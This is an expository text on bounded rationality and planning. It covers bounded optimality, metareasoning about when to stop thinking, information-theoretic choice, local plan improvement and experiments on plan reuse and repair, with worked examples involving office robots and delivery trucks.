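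The standard is less useful if it ignores the agent's limits. Suppose two office robots each earn 15 on a day when the best plan was worth 19. One had no time to consider refilling the paper trays, while the other had time but never checked them. Both fall short by 4, but only the second could have done better with the same equipment. A designer needs a standard that separates these cases.

### The best program for a machine

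Russell and Subramanian propose such a standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, after describing two others that they find unsatisfactory. A perfectly rational agent always acts to maximize expected value, but calculation takes time, so no such agent exists in any nontrivial environment. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this second standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move.

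Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of acts. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected value of everything that happens when program l runs on M. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l_opt = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, **E**),

that is, a program with the highest expected value of all those the machine can run. The designer supplies the values, and the program needn't represent them or calculate with them. If thinking for too long loses a chess game on time, V already includes that loss.

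A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite set of programs, L, so at least one is best, provided that each has a definite expected value. The extension argument doesn't rule out a best program. A program controls everything the agent does while it runs, so nobody can improve a losing program by adding an unrelated errand. If the resulting program fits in the machine, it is already in L.

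Choosing among programs instead of plans makes the list shorter, but still far too long to go through. By Ginsberg's count, Pollock's agent with 300 features has at least 2^(2^300) universal plans, while a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of the universal plans are therefore too large for such a computer, and bounded optimality excludes them.

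### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian use a simplified mail sorter to show how a designer can find the best program without such a list. The machine scans the address on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a known accuracy. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the next letter arrives, the machine stops and acts on the most accurate result it has.

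If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If instead each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time. Running several procedures can help only when the arrival time is uncertain.

Suppose a quick procedure for sorting a letter takes 1 second and is right half the time, while a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0.

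| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Slow only | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the last row, there is a 0.4 chance that the letter arrives after the quick procedure finishes but before the slow one does, and a 0.5 chance that both finish.

With many procedures, the designer can save work by proving that some best sequence runs from less accurate to more accurate. A less accurate procedure that comes after a more accurate one never changes the result, so removing it loses nothing and lets later procedures finish sooner. The designer can then build up the best sequence with a table. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t. Then

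S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t)) ],

where tᵢ is the running time of procedure i, qᵢ is its accuracy, and P(t) is the chance that the next letter has arrived by time t. The last term is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the chance that the procedure finishes in time. For the slow procedure above, it is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises the value from 0.45 to 0.65.

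In their simulation, Russell and Subramanian used 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives 59% after 1 second and 99% after 5. Forty networks can be ordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways, but filling in the table takes on the order of 40² × 820 steps, or 1.3 million, where 820 is the networks' total running time in seconds.

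They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which chose the network with a 50% or 90% chance of finishing before the next letter. The best sequence and the best single network both did best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better without extra computing power. The 90% rule did badly when letters came quickly, and the 50% rule when they came slowly.

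The sequence also handled irregular arrivals better than the single network. When the researchers made the gaps between letters more variable without changing the average, its performance hardly fell and its lead grew. A designer of other agents could likewise provide a quick default answer before a slower and better one. But the 7% depends on an assumed accuracy curve, and sorting one letter has no effect on the next, whereas a planetary rover's decisions affect later ones.

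### Moving the work to the designer

The mail sorter's designer compares the programs once, so the machine only has to run the best one. This helps if the designer has more time or computing power than the agent, and if the agent will use the result often. Suppose the design work uses resources worth as much as 10,000 correctly sorted letters and raises the average value of each letter by 0.05. The improvement makes up for the design work after 200,000 letters, or about 23 days at six letters a minute.

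Moving the work gains nothing if the agent will face the problem only once, or if the designer can't predict the environment. The best program for one set of environments may do poorly in another. A designer can often estimate the gaps between letters, but may not be able to predict the sandstorms and new kinds of sand that Pollock's rover meets. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that a learning agent may have to keep rewriting its program as the old one becomes obsolete.

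The designer can learn some of what she needs from experience. Suppose a learning method finds procedures whose accuracy is within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates each accuracy to within ε′. Russell and Subramanian prove that the value of a sequence built from these procedures is, with high probability, within ε + 2ε′ of the best program's value. If ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, this bound is 0.04. They assume that the environment stays the same while the program learns.

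Even so, strict bounded optimality is a demanding target, because a small change in the machine may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

Here V\* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster or given k times the memory. A machine better by a fixed factor is enough for the program to match any rival, however complex the environment becomes.

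This standard lets a designer build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer so far. It matches a program designed for a 9-second deadline once it finishes its 16-second run, after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds. A machine four times as fast gets there in under 8 seconds, before an interruption at 9 seconds. The same factor of four is enough for any interruption time, if each run is exactly the best for its own deadline.

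The definition is useful only if the factor k is small. A program that needs a machine a million times faster also meets it, but would be impractical in a delivery robot.

### Good procedures that make bad choices

A good procedure will sometimes choose a bad plan. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She takes the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150.

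Herbert Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so on his view she was right to book the room. The economist Frank Knight said instead that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the effort. Thorstad finds Knight's wording uncomfortably paradoxical, but he also objects to judging an act entirely by the procedure behind it.

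His counterexample is the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible person lets some mistakes through. Her policy on when to check may be rational even though the method she used on this puzzle was unreliable, but we can't say both if we judge everything by the policy.

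Separating standards from procedures lets us say that booking the expensive room was a mistake and that the traveller's habit may still have been the best one available to her. The mistake doesn't show that she had a better habit to choose, just as Rosie's use of the worse tube didn't count against her design.

### When to stop thinking

An agent can also control its thinking as it goes. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good described the aim as maximizing expected value after taking the costs of deliberation into account. The earlier comparison for looking at more plans applies to thinking of any kind, which is worthwhile if this value is positive:

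value of thinking = expected value of the choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking.

Suppose the office robot values going to office 1 at 10. It knows that going to office 2 is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability, depending on whether a corridor is open. Office 2 is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the robot goes to office 1. It could find out whether the corridor is open by spending a minute working through the building's schedule, but this would reduce the value of either trip by 1.

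If the corridor is open, the robot will switch to office 2 and get 14; if not, it will stay with office 1 and get 10. The expected value of its choice after thinking is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, so thinking is worth 12 − 10 − 1 = 1. If office 1 were worth 15, the robot should not think, because no result could change its choice.

This rule can stop the agent too early if it considers only one step of thinking at a time. Suppose office 2 is worth 8 on average but depends on two independent facts, each of which raises or lowers its value by 1.5. Learning one fact changes the estimate to 9.5 or 6.5, both below 10, so the first step appears worthless. But if both facts are favourable, which happens a quarter of the time, office 2 is worth 11 and the robot gains 1.

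The expected gain from checking both is therefore 0.25. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the robot makes the second only when the first goes well, the average reduction is 0.15. This is less than the gain, so the robot should start checking, but it had to plan its thinking two steps ahead to find this out. With more facts to check, planning the checks can be harder than choosing an office. Russell and Subramanian make this point in general, but add that simple approximations, such as policies that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, have still proved useful.

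One alternative that takes little computation is to fix the amount of thinking in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that draw a search budget at random, plan until it runs out, and carry out the partial plan. They plan again only when they reach the end of that plan or something unexpected happens. In one example, an agent uses up a key to get closer to a gem before realizing that it needed to collect two other keys. The researchers built this model to infer what an agent wants from imperfect behaviour, so they didn't need to show that the budget is a good one.

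### Deciding how to decide

Calculating the value of thinking also takes time, so metareasoning leads to the same regress as deciding whether to look for more plans. Savage's theory implies that a person betting on a distant digit of π should work out the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize. Savage saw the difficulty and asked whether the theory could allow for that cost, or whether doing so would "entail paradox".

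Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, argues that it need not. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number, so in one sense it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. Calculation then rules out possibilities, as observation does.

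The agent therefore has more than two options, since it could also try to find out whether the number is prime. It may be unsure which method to use, so ways of choosing a method are options too. Lipman writes U(O) for the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U(O)) for the options it has once every way of resolving that uncertainty is included. He starts with the basic acts and keeps enlarging the set until

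O = D(U(O)).

At that point, the set of options already includes every way of thinking further about them, and the agent takes the option that seems best to it. Lipman proves that such a set always exists, although reaching it may require continuing the sequence beyond all the finite steps.

Economists construct this sequence to describe the agent's situation completely, and the agent doesn't go through it. Lipman's result therefore shows that one can consistently model a limited agent as choosing the procedure that seems best to the agent. The agent's perceptions may be quite wrong, so the result doesn't assure a designer that the choice is good.

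Thorstad doubts that such models describe the problems that limited agents face. Each further level is harder to solve than the last, and the benefits soon shrink. He also reports Philippe Mongin's result that, in a related approach, a solution exists only if the agent's procedure picks the same act whatever the facts are. Such a procedure ignores evidence, so it is rarely rational.

*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that in everyday life people do stop at some level, and says a theory should explain what makes it rational to stop there. Sometimes a bound is enough to justify stopping. If the robot's present choice is worth at most 2 less than the best possible one, and any further thinking would lose at least 3, it should act now. It doesn't need to compare ways of thinking, because no amount of thinking at any level could gain more than 2. But the robot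 needs to have the bound already, or lose almost nothing in getting it.

Bounded optimality stops the regress for the agent in another way. The designer compares whole programs, including any reasoning they do about their own reasoning, and the agent runs the one she chooses. Russell and Subramanian think that the difficulty can be resolved only at this level, where one design covers many decisions. The designer still has to decide how long to spend on the design, so she faces a regress of her own. Bounded optimality also gives her a standard for judging programs but no procedure for finding the best one for her machine, and she may be unable to find it, just as Pollock's agent can't find the best universal plan.

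### Paying to depart from a default

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) reject metareasoning as a general solution. They point out that subtracting the effort of thinking from the value of each plan only creates a new maximization problem, which is usually harder and takes effort of its own. In their account, the agent keeps looking for a good plan until it runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee. It doesn't calculate the effort involved, but an observer can describe it as if it had traded value against effort.

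They describe that trade with a default distribution Q, which gives the probability that the agent would pick each plan without deliberating. Deliberation changes Q into another distribution P, and larger changes cost more. The agent's P is the one that maximizes

F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Here x is a plan and U(x) is its value. The first sum is the expected value of the agent's choice. The second measures how far P is from Q, and 1/α is the price of each unit of that distance. The solution is

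P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) e^(αU(x)).

As α grows, the penalty for thinking shrinks and the agent almost always picks a best plan. When α is 0, the agent keeps its default. Suppose the office robot chooses between the two offices at random by default, and α is 0.5.

| Chance of going to office 1 | Expected value | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
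| 0.73 | 9.46 | 0.22 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.39 | 8.61 |

The middle row shows the solution. Hesitating like this makes little sense with two plans whose values are known, but it is more reasonable when there are too many plans to examine.

The agent doesn't have to calculate P for every plan. It can draw a plan at random from Q and accept it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest value any plan could have. If it rejects the plan, it draws another. Ortega and colleagues prove that this gives each plan exactly the probability P(x). The average number of plans the agent examines is

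e^(αU\*) / Z.

This number depends on how common good plans are under the default, not on how many plans there are. To illustrate this, Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million plans. They took evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, squared them to get the plans' values, and made every plan equally likely by default. For that case, their formulas give these averages:

| α | Plans examined | Value of the chosen plan |
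|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.99 |
| Compare every plan | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

The number of draws varies, but with α at 10, the agent needs 85 draws for a 99% chance of accepting a plan. It gives up the last tenth of the value and avoids nearly all the work. It could get the same result from a billion plans if their values were spread the same way.

However, an agent that can remember what it has seen doesn't need this method. If it draws 19 plans and keeps the best one, the expected value is 19/21, or about 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 in the table. The formula penalizes departing from the default, which is different from penalizing the examination of plans. A designer whose robot is short of time should check which penalty fits the robot's situation.

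The method also requires a value for U\*. With α at 10, setting U\* 0.1 too high raises the average number of draws from 19 to 51. If useful errands never run out and their total value has no limit, no finite U\* is high enough. If good plans are rare under the default, the agent may draw thousands of bad ones before a good one. A plan drawn at random for a planetary rover would almost certainly be useless, so most of the designer's work goes into building a default that already favours sensible plans.

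## When small improvements lead to good plans

A good default gives an agent a sensible plan to start from. Under Pollock's locally global planning, the agent then improves its master plan one change at a time until it can't find a change that helps. It has then reached a local optimum, a plan that no permitted change improves. A much better plan may still exist, and whether the agent finds it depends on which changes it considers.

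### Stuck with the joint trip

An agent that makes only small improvements can get stuck, as in the earlier example of the gold and the silver. If each change may drop at most one plan and add at most one, the joint trip, worth 67, is a local optimum, even though the two single trips together are worth 80. Adding a single trip to the joint one wastes 5, because the extra trip has nothing to carry. To reach 80, the agent must be allowed to drop one plan and add two in the same change.

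Checking takes longer when each change can involve more plans. Suppose an agent has adopted 30 plans and has thought of 100 others. It can drop up to two plans in 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 ways and add up to two in 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 ways. If we exclude the case where it drops and adds nothing, there are 466 × 5,051 − 1 = 2,353,765 possible changes.

| Most plans dropped, and most added | Possible changes | Time at 1,000 a second |
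|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,130 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 2,353,765 | 39 minutes |
| 3 | 754,715,025 | almost 9 days |

Even three may not be enough. Suppose the truck has ten loads to move. Moving them all in one joint trip is worth 67 after the expected damage, and a separate trip for each load is worth 10. Ten separate trips are worth 100, but six are worth only 60, so the agent gains by giving up the joint trip only if it adds at least seven separate trips at once. There are about 16 billion ways to pick seven plans from 100.

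As with two loads, the agent can avoid most of this work by adding plans only for the goals that a deletion leaves without a plan. It then evaluates one large change instead of billions.

The order in which the agent considers plans can also affect the outcome. Suppose the agent with two loads starts with no plans and considers each of the three trips once, making any permitted change that helps. If it considers both single trips first, it adopts them and keeps them, for a value of 80. If it considers the joint trip first or second, it ends at 67. Only two of the six orders lead to 80. Always making the most valuable change doesn't help, because the agent then starts with the joint trip.

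If the agent tries five random orders, it has a chance of 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%, of finding the better plan. But it has to try them before the truck leaves with both loads.

Other plans are worth adopting only together. Suppose a talk is worth 30 and needs a projector and a screen, which the office robot can fetch from different rooms. Each errand subtracts 5, so one alone is worth −5, but both together are worth 20. If the robot considers one errand at a time and adds it only if it improves the plan, it will fetch neither. If it works backwards from the talk, as Pollock recommends, it will plan both errands, because the talk requires both.

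Working backwards helps less when the plans serve different goals. Suppose the robot has two parcels for a distant depot. Delivering each parcel is worth 25 and the journey is worth −30, so again each delivery is worth −5 alone and the two are worth 20 together. If the robot considers each parcel's goal separately, it will reject both deliveries unless it keeps a list of rejected plans and checks whether any of them could share a journey.

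### When each addition is worth less than the last

Choosing one plan at a time works better when plans overlap than when they need each other. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher gave a guarantee for such cases in 1978. Let f(S) be the value of a set of plans S. Returns diminish if adding a plan x to a small set A always gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set B that contains A:

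f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B).

Suppose also that having no plans is worth 0, that adding a plan never lowers the value, and that the agent may adopt at most k plans. If it repeatedly adds the plan with the largest gain, its final set is worth at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best possible value. This is 75% for two plans and about 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

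To see why, let V be the value of the best set of k plans and v the value of the agent's current set. Adding all k of those plans to the current set would raise its value to at least V. Since returns diminish, the gains from adding each plan separately must total at least V − v, so at least one of them adds (V − v)/k or more. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left.

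For example, suppose the office robot has time to put a notice on two of three boards. Eight people read the first-floor board and eight others read the second-floor board. Nine people read the board by the lift. Five of them also read the first-floor board, and the other four also read the second-floor board. The robot starts with the lift and then adds the second floor, reaching 9 + 4 = 13 people. The two floor boards would have reached 16, so the robot gets 81% of the best value.

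Replacing the lift board with the first-floor board fixes this, raising the total from 13 to 16. More generally, under the same conditions, if the agent has k plans and can't gain by swapping one of them for another, the value of its set, v, is at least half the value of the best set of k plans, V. This is because each plan it has must contribute at least as much as any other plan would add. These contributions total at most v, so adding the k plans in the best set would gain at most v, and V can't exceed 2v.

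Neither guarantee covers plans that are valuable only together. Suppose a robot has time for two errands, and fetching the projector and screen for a talk carries no penalty. Each item is worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 30. Two dusting jobs are worth 1 each. The robot chooses the dusting, for a total of 2, which is about 7% of the best value. Swapping a single errand doesn't improve the result. If the talk were more valuable, the percentage would be lower.

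The truck case fails a different condition, that adding a plan never lowers the value. Returns do diminish, since a trip for the silver adds 35 to an empty plan, but the same trip adds −5 once the joint trip is in place. The 63% guarantee can also fail when errands differ in length, because the agent's limit is then time rather than the number of plans. If one job worth 10 takes all day and ten jobs worth 9 each would fit into the same day, an agent that takes the largest gain first gets 10 instead of 90. A designer can therefore rely on the guarantee for a narrow choice such as the notice boards, but not for a whole master plan.

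### How long improvement can take

An agent may also need a very long time to reach a local optimum. Suppose a plan consists of three yes-or-no choices, written as 0 or 1, and the value of its eight versions rises in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each version differs from the next in one choice. An agent that accepts any improvement could go through all eight, although the last differs from the first in only one choice. With 30 choices arranged in the same way, it could make about a billion changes.

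In this example, an agent that always made the most valuable change would finish in one step, but that rule can be slow on other problems. In 1988, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied problems in which a program can quickly find a first solution, calculate its value, and either find a better solution nearby or establish that there isn't one. They showed that some of these problems are the hardest of their kind. A fast way to find a local optimum for one of the hardest problems would give a fast way for every problem of this kind, but nobody has found one.

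In 1991, Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis added a problem that closely resembles improving a master plan. Each option has a value, each pair of options may help or hinder each other, and the agent may add or drop one option at a time.

These results concern the worst cases, and a designer can limit the number of changes by having the agent ignore small gains. If the agent starts with a plan worth 10, no plan is worth more than 1,000, and it accepts only changes that raise the value by at least 1%, it can make at most 462 changes, because 10 × 1.01^463 is more than 1,000. But it may ignore many small improvements that would add up to a large one.

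### Starting from an old plan

Pollock assumes that an agent can often repair its plans without planning from scratch. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) examined whether starting from an old plan makes planning provably easier. They used the same kind of planning problem as Bylander, with true-or-false conditions and no uncertainty.

Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, modifying a plan is as hard as making a new one, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition. If such modifications were always easy, an agent could easily solve any planning problem by starting with an empty plan and adding one goal condition at a time.

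Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make repair harder. Nebel and Koehler found restricted problems for which a program can quickly make a new plan, but finding a plan that keeps a required number of old steps is NP-complete. A plan with 20 steps has about a million combinations of steps that the agent might keep, and many of them may not fit into any plan that reaches the new goal. In general, the agent also can't quickly work out the largest part it can keep and then fill in the rest, because finding that part can be as hard as planning.

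Pollock doesn't require the agent to keep as much of the old plan as possible, so the additional difficulty of doing so doesn't count against his rule. It matters to a designer who wants few changes, perhaps because other people rely on the old plan. Nebel and Koehler recommend conservative changes only when keeping the old plan is itself a goal, not as a way to save time.

An agent with a library of old plans also has to choose one. It may need to match the objects in an old plan with those in the new problem, and Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the best matching is NP-hard. One program they tested, SPA, tried every matching. Eight blocks can be matched with eight others in 40,320 ways, and twelve with twelve in about 479 million. When SPA adapted a nine-block plan to a problem with eight blocks, matching the blocks took longer than changing the plan.

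An old plan can still save time on the problems an agent usually meets. Nebel and Koehler mention factories that make new production plans by modifying those for similar products, which works well because similar designs need similar plans. They also warn that the block puzzles researchers had used to demonstrate reuse were unusually easy. In the examples they examined, a program could build the required stack from the bottom up without having to put any block aside.

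### Replacing one part at a time

Experiments with larger problems give a more encouraging picture of local improvement. Siddiqui and Haslum (2015), in *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, tested BDPO2, a program that tries to make an existing plan cheaper. The program knows the starting state, the goal, and the cost and effects of every act. It repeats four steps:

1. Find groups of steps that belong together, and remove any restrictions on their order that the plan doesn't need.
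2. Choose part of the plan, called a window.
3. Give another planner a short time, initially 15 seconds, to find a cheaper way to do what that part does for the rest of the plan.
4. If it succeeds, put the cheaper part into the plan.

This method would let the truck agent escape from 67. If the window is the joint trip, the replacement must deliver both loads but may contain any number of trips. The planner can therefore replace the joint trip with two trips without searching through unrelated pairs of plans.

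Siddiqui and Haslum used 182 large problems from 21 domains (families of similar problems). For most problems, the starting plan was the best one that LAMA, a well-known planner, had found in an hour. For the rest, it came from IBaCoP2, a planner in a 2014 competition. They gave each method up to seven hours of computing time per problem, except beam-stack search, the slowest, which ran for up to 24 hours.

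| Method | How it looks for a cheaper plan | Starting plans improved |
|---|---|---|
| BDPO2 | Replaces parts of the plan | 147 |
| Plan neighbourhood graph search | Looks for shortcuts close to the plan | 133 |
| Iterated bounded-cost search | Searches for a cheaper complete plan | 66 |
| Beam-stack search | Searches for a cheaper complete plan with limited memory | 14 |

The two methods that stayed close to the existing plan improved far more plans than the two that searched for complete plans. Giving LAMA more time was also less effective. Between the first and seventh hours, LAMA improved its plans for 21.3% of the problems it had solved, while other methods found better plans for a further 51.6%.

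The best results came from searching for shortcuts first and then running BDPO2. This combination matched the best plan from any method on 66% of the problems in the final comparison. But the researchers could prove only 4% of its plans optimal, so the experiment shows which method did better, but often not how far its plans were from optimal.

Siddiqui and Haslum also had to deal with local optima. An earlier improvement could lead the program to keep working on the same part of the plan, so they had it combine improvements from different parts before starting another round. In two domains, Floortile and Hiking, starting from a worse plan often led to a better result. The same thing happens in the truck example. An agent that starts with the gold alone, worth 45, can add the silver and reach 80, while one that starts with the joint trip, worth 67, stays there.

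Separating unrelated steps was also important. BDPO2 normally begins by relaxing the order of a plan's steps. When it skipped this stage and started from plans that were already good, it gained 28.7% less. A plan may alternate between two jobs, so that no short run of consecutive steps contains all of either one. Relaxing the order lets the program bring the steps of one job together and replace them as a unit.

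Shoma Endo, Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga tested a simpler method in a paper in ICAPS's *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Heuristics and Search for Domain-independent Planning* (2016). They gave LAMA 15 minutes for each of 958 problems, and it solved 828. They then gave each improvement method another 15 minutes to reduce the cost of those plans.

| Use of the second 15 minutes | Average cost compared with the starting plan |
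|---|---|
| Continue running LAMA | 99.3% |
| Search for shortcuts near the plan | 96.0% |
| Replace random windows of ten steps | 95.9% |
| Replace the windows that look most wasteful | 93.3% |
| Remove unnecessary steps, then replace the most wasteful windows | 91.8% |

To find wasteful windows, the program estimates the lowest cost of getting from one point in the plan to another and divides it by the plan's actual cost between those points. It tries the windows with the lowest ratios first, stops each attempt after three minutes, and tries shorter windows when an attempt fails.

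Choosing windows at random did about as well as the more complicated search for shortcuts, and choosing them carefully did better. But none of the local methods reduced the total cost on either set of problems from Openstacks, a production-scheduling domain. When LAMA continued its search for complete plans, it reduced the cost to 98.7% on one set and 97.8% on the other. A likely reason, according to Siddiqui and Haslum, is that the smallest part of an Openstacks plan that a program can improve is often almost the whole plan. A designer who relies mostly on local changes should therefore still set aside some time to search for complete plans.

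### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent may also have to change a plan because it no longer works. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared repairing such a plan with making a new one. Their repair program, built in 2006 from a planner called LPG, kept more of the old plan. They also showed that repair could be faster, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which studies repair for planners that split tasks into subtasks.

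The usual measure of how much a plan has changed, from Fox and colleagues, adds the steps the agent drops to the steps it adds:

D(P, P′) = |P − P′| + |P′ − P|.

Here P is the old plan, P′ is the new one, and each pair of vertical bars gives the number of steps in one plan but not in the other. Each occurrence of a repeated step counts, and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

The plan with the fewest changes may not be the best one. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, describe a robot that is on its way to a key when it finds a wall across its route. It has two ways to continue:

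| Route from the wall | Moves | Old moves dropped | New moves added | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the old route | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Go around and rejoin the old route | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Rejoining the old route changes less but takes two more moves. Suppose each move adds a penalty of 1 and each change adds a penalty of s, perhaps because a person has to check it. Rejoining is then better only if 8 + 7s is less than 6 + 11s, that is, if s is more than 0.5.

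Saetti and Scala tested repair on 106 problems from a 2018 planning competition. They created three new versions of each problem by taking 1, 2 or 5 random actions from the starting state, and supplied a plan for the original version. They turned repair into an ordinary planning problem in which each changed step adds a penalty, so the solution with the lowest total penalty is the plan closest to the old one. The table shows how many problems two planners solved within 30 minutes, using the simpler of two ways of encoding the changes. One planner, Delfi1, had won the 2018 competition. The other used A*, a standard search method, with no estimate of the distance to the goal.

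| Random acts | A*, new plan | A*, repair | Delfi1, new plan | Delfi1, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | 82 | 73 |
| 5 | 59 | 50 | 79 | 67 |

Repair became less successful as the situation differed more from the one the old plan was made for. Saetti and Scala suggest that the program keeps trying to reuse steps that no longer help. The stronger planner gained no clear advantage from repair even after one random action. However, planning anew and repairing were different tasks, because a new plan had to have the lowest cost, while a repaired one had to have the fewest changes.

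Repair compared better with planning from scratch when the planners didn't have to find the best answer. LAMA solved 247 problems either way, and another fast planner, BFWS, solved 182 by repair and 173 from scratch. The number of random acts made little difference. But in the Termes domain, where the old plans were very long, LAMA solved only 28 problems by repair and 42 from scratch. On the Termes problems it solved both ways, its repaired plans differed from the old ones by 950 steps on average, compared with 672 for plans made from scratch.

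Having more old plans to choose from didn't help either. A* solved 190 problems when it could repair whichever of two old plans needed fewer changes, but 173 when it had five to choose from. An agent with a large library of plans may therefore do better to pick a promising one quickly than to look for the closest one.

A designer can also have the agent try repair briefly and make a new plan if repair fails. Suppose a repair attempt takes r minutes and succeeds with probability q, while making a new plan takes n minutes. Trying repair first takes r + (1 − q)n minutes on average, which is less than n if r is less than qn. For example, if a repair attempt takes 2 minutes and a new plan takes 10, trying repair first saves time on average if repair succeeds more than a fifth of the time. The agent could learn q separately for small and large disturbances, since the results for A* suggest that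 q may differ between them.

### Improvement in a changing world

Unlike Pollock's rover, the programs in these experiments had exact information about what every act would do, so they could check that a replacement preserved everything the rest of the plan needed. The design therefore guaranteed Pollock's third assumption, that the agent can discover harmful interactions with a feasible amount of reasoning. If the rover doesn't know that a shorter route crosses loose sand, it may mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

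The experiments also kept the goals fixed. A program that replaces one part of a plan at a time may find quicker ways for the office robot to dust the shelves, but it won't suggest delivering medicine instead. The experiments therefore support local improvement as a way to reach goals the agent has already chosen. Choosing between goals is a separate problem that may require the agent to change many plans at once.

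The programs could also run for hours while nothing else happened. Suppose the office robot's current plan costs 100, and another 15 minutes of planning would reduce this to 92, about the best average result that Endo and colleagues obtained. If there is a 0.5 chance that a new request will make the plan useless before the robot carries it out, the expected saving is only 4. The robot should spend the 15 minutes only if the delay costs less than 4.

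A designer could measure these effects by replaying the robot's past working days and revealing each request only when it originally arrived. The robot that earned 15 on a day when the best plan was worth 19 might earn 18 if the designer let it search much longer at each decision, without counting the extra time. In that case, it lost 3 points by stopping its search too early. Better planning could recover some of them, depending on how much time the robot really has. It may be unable to earn the last point, because that could require knowing about requests before they arrived.
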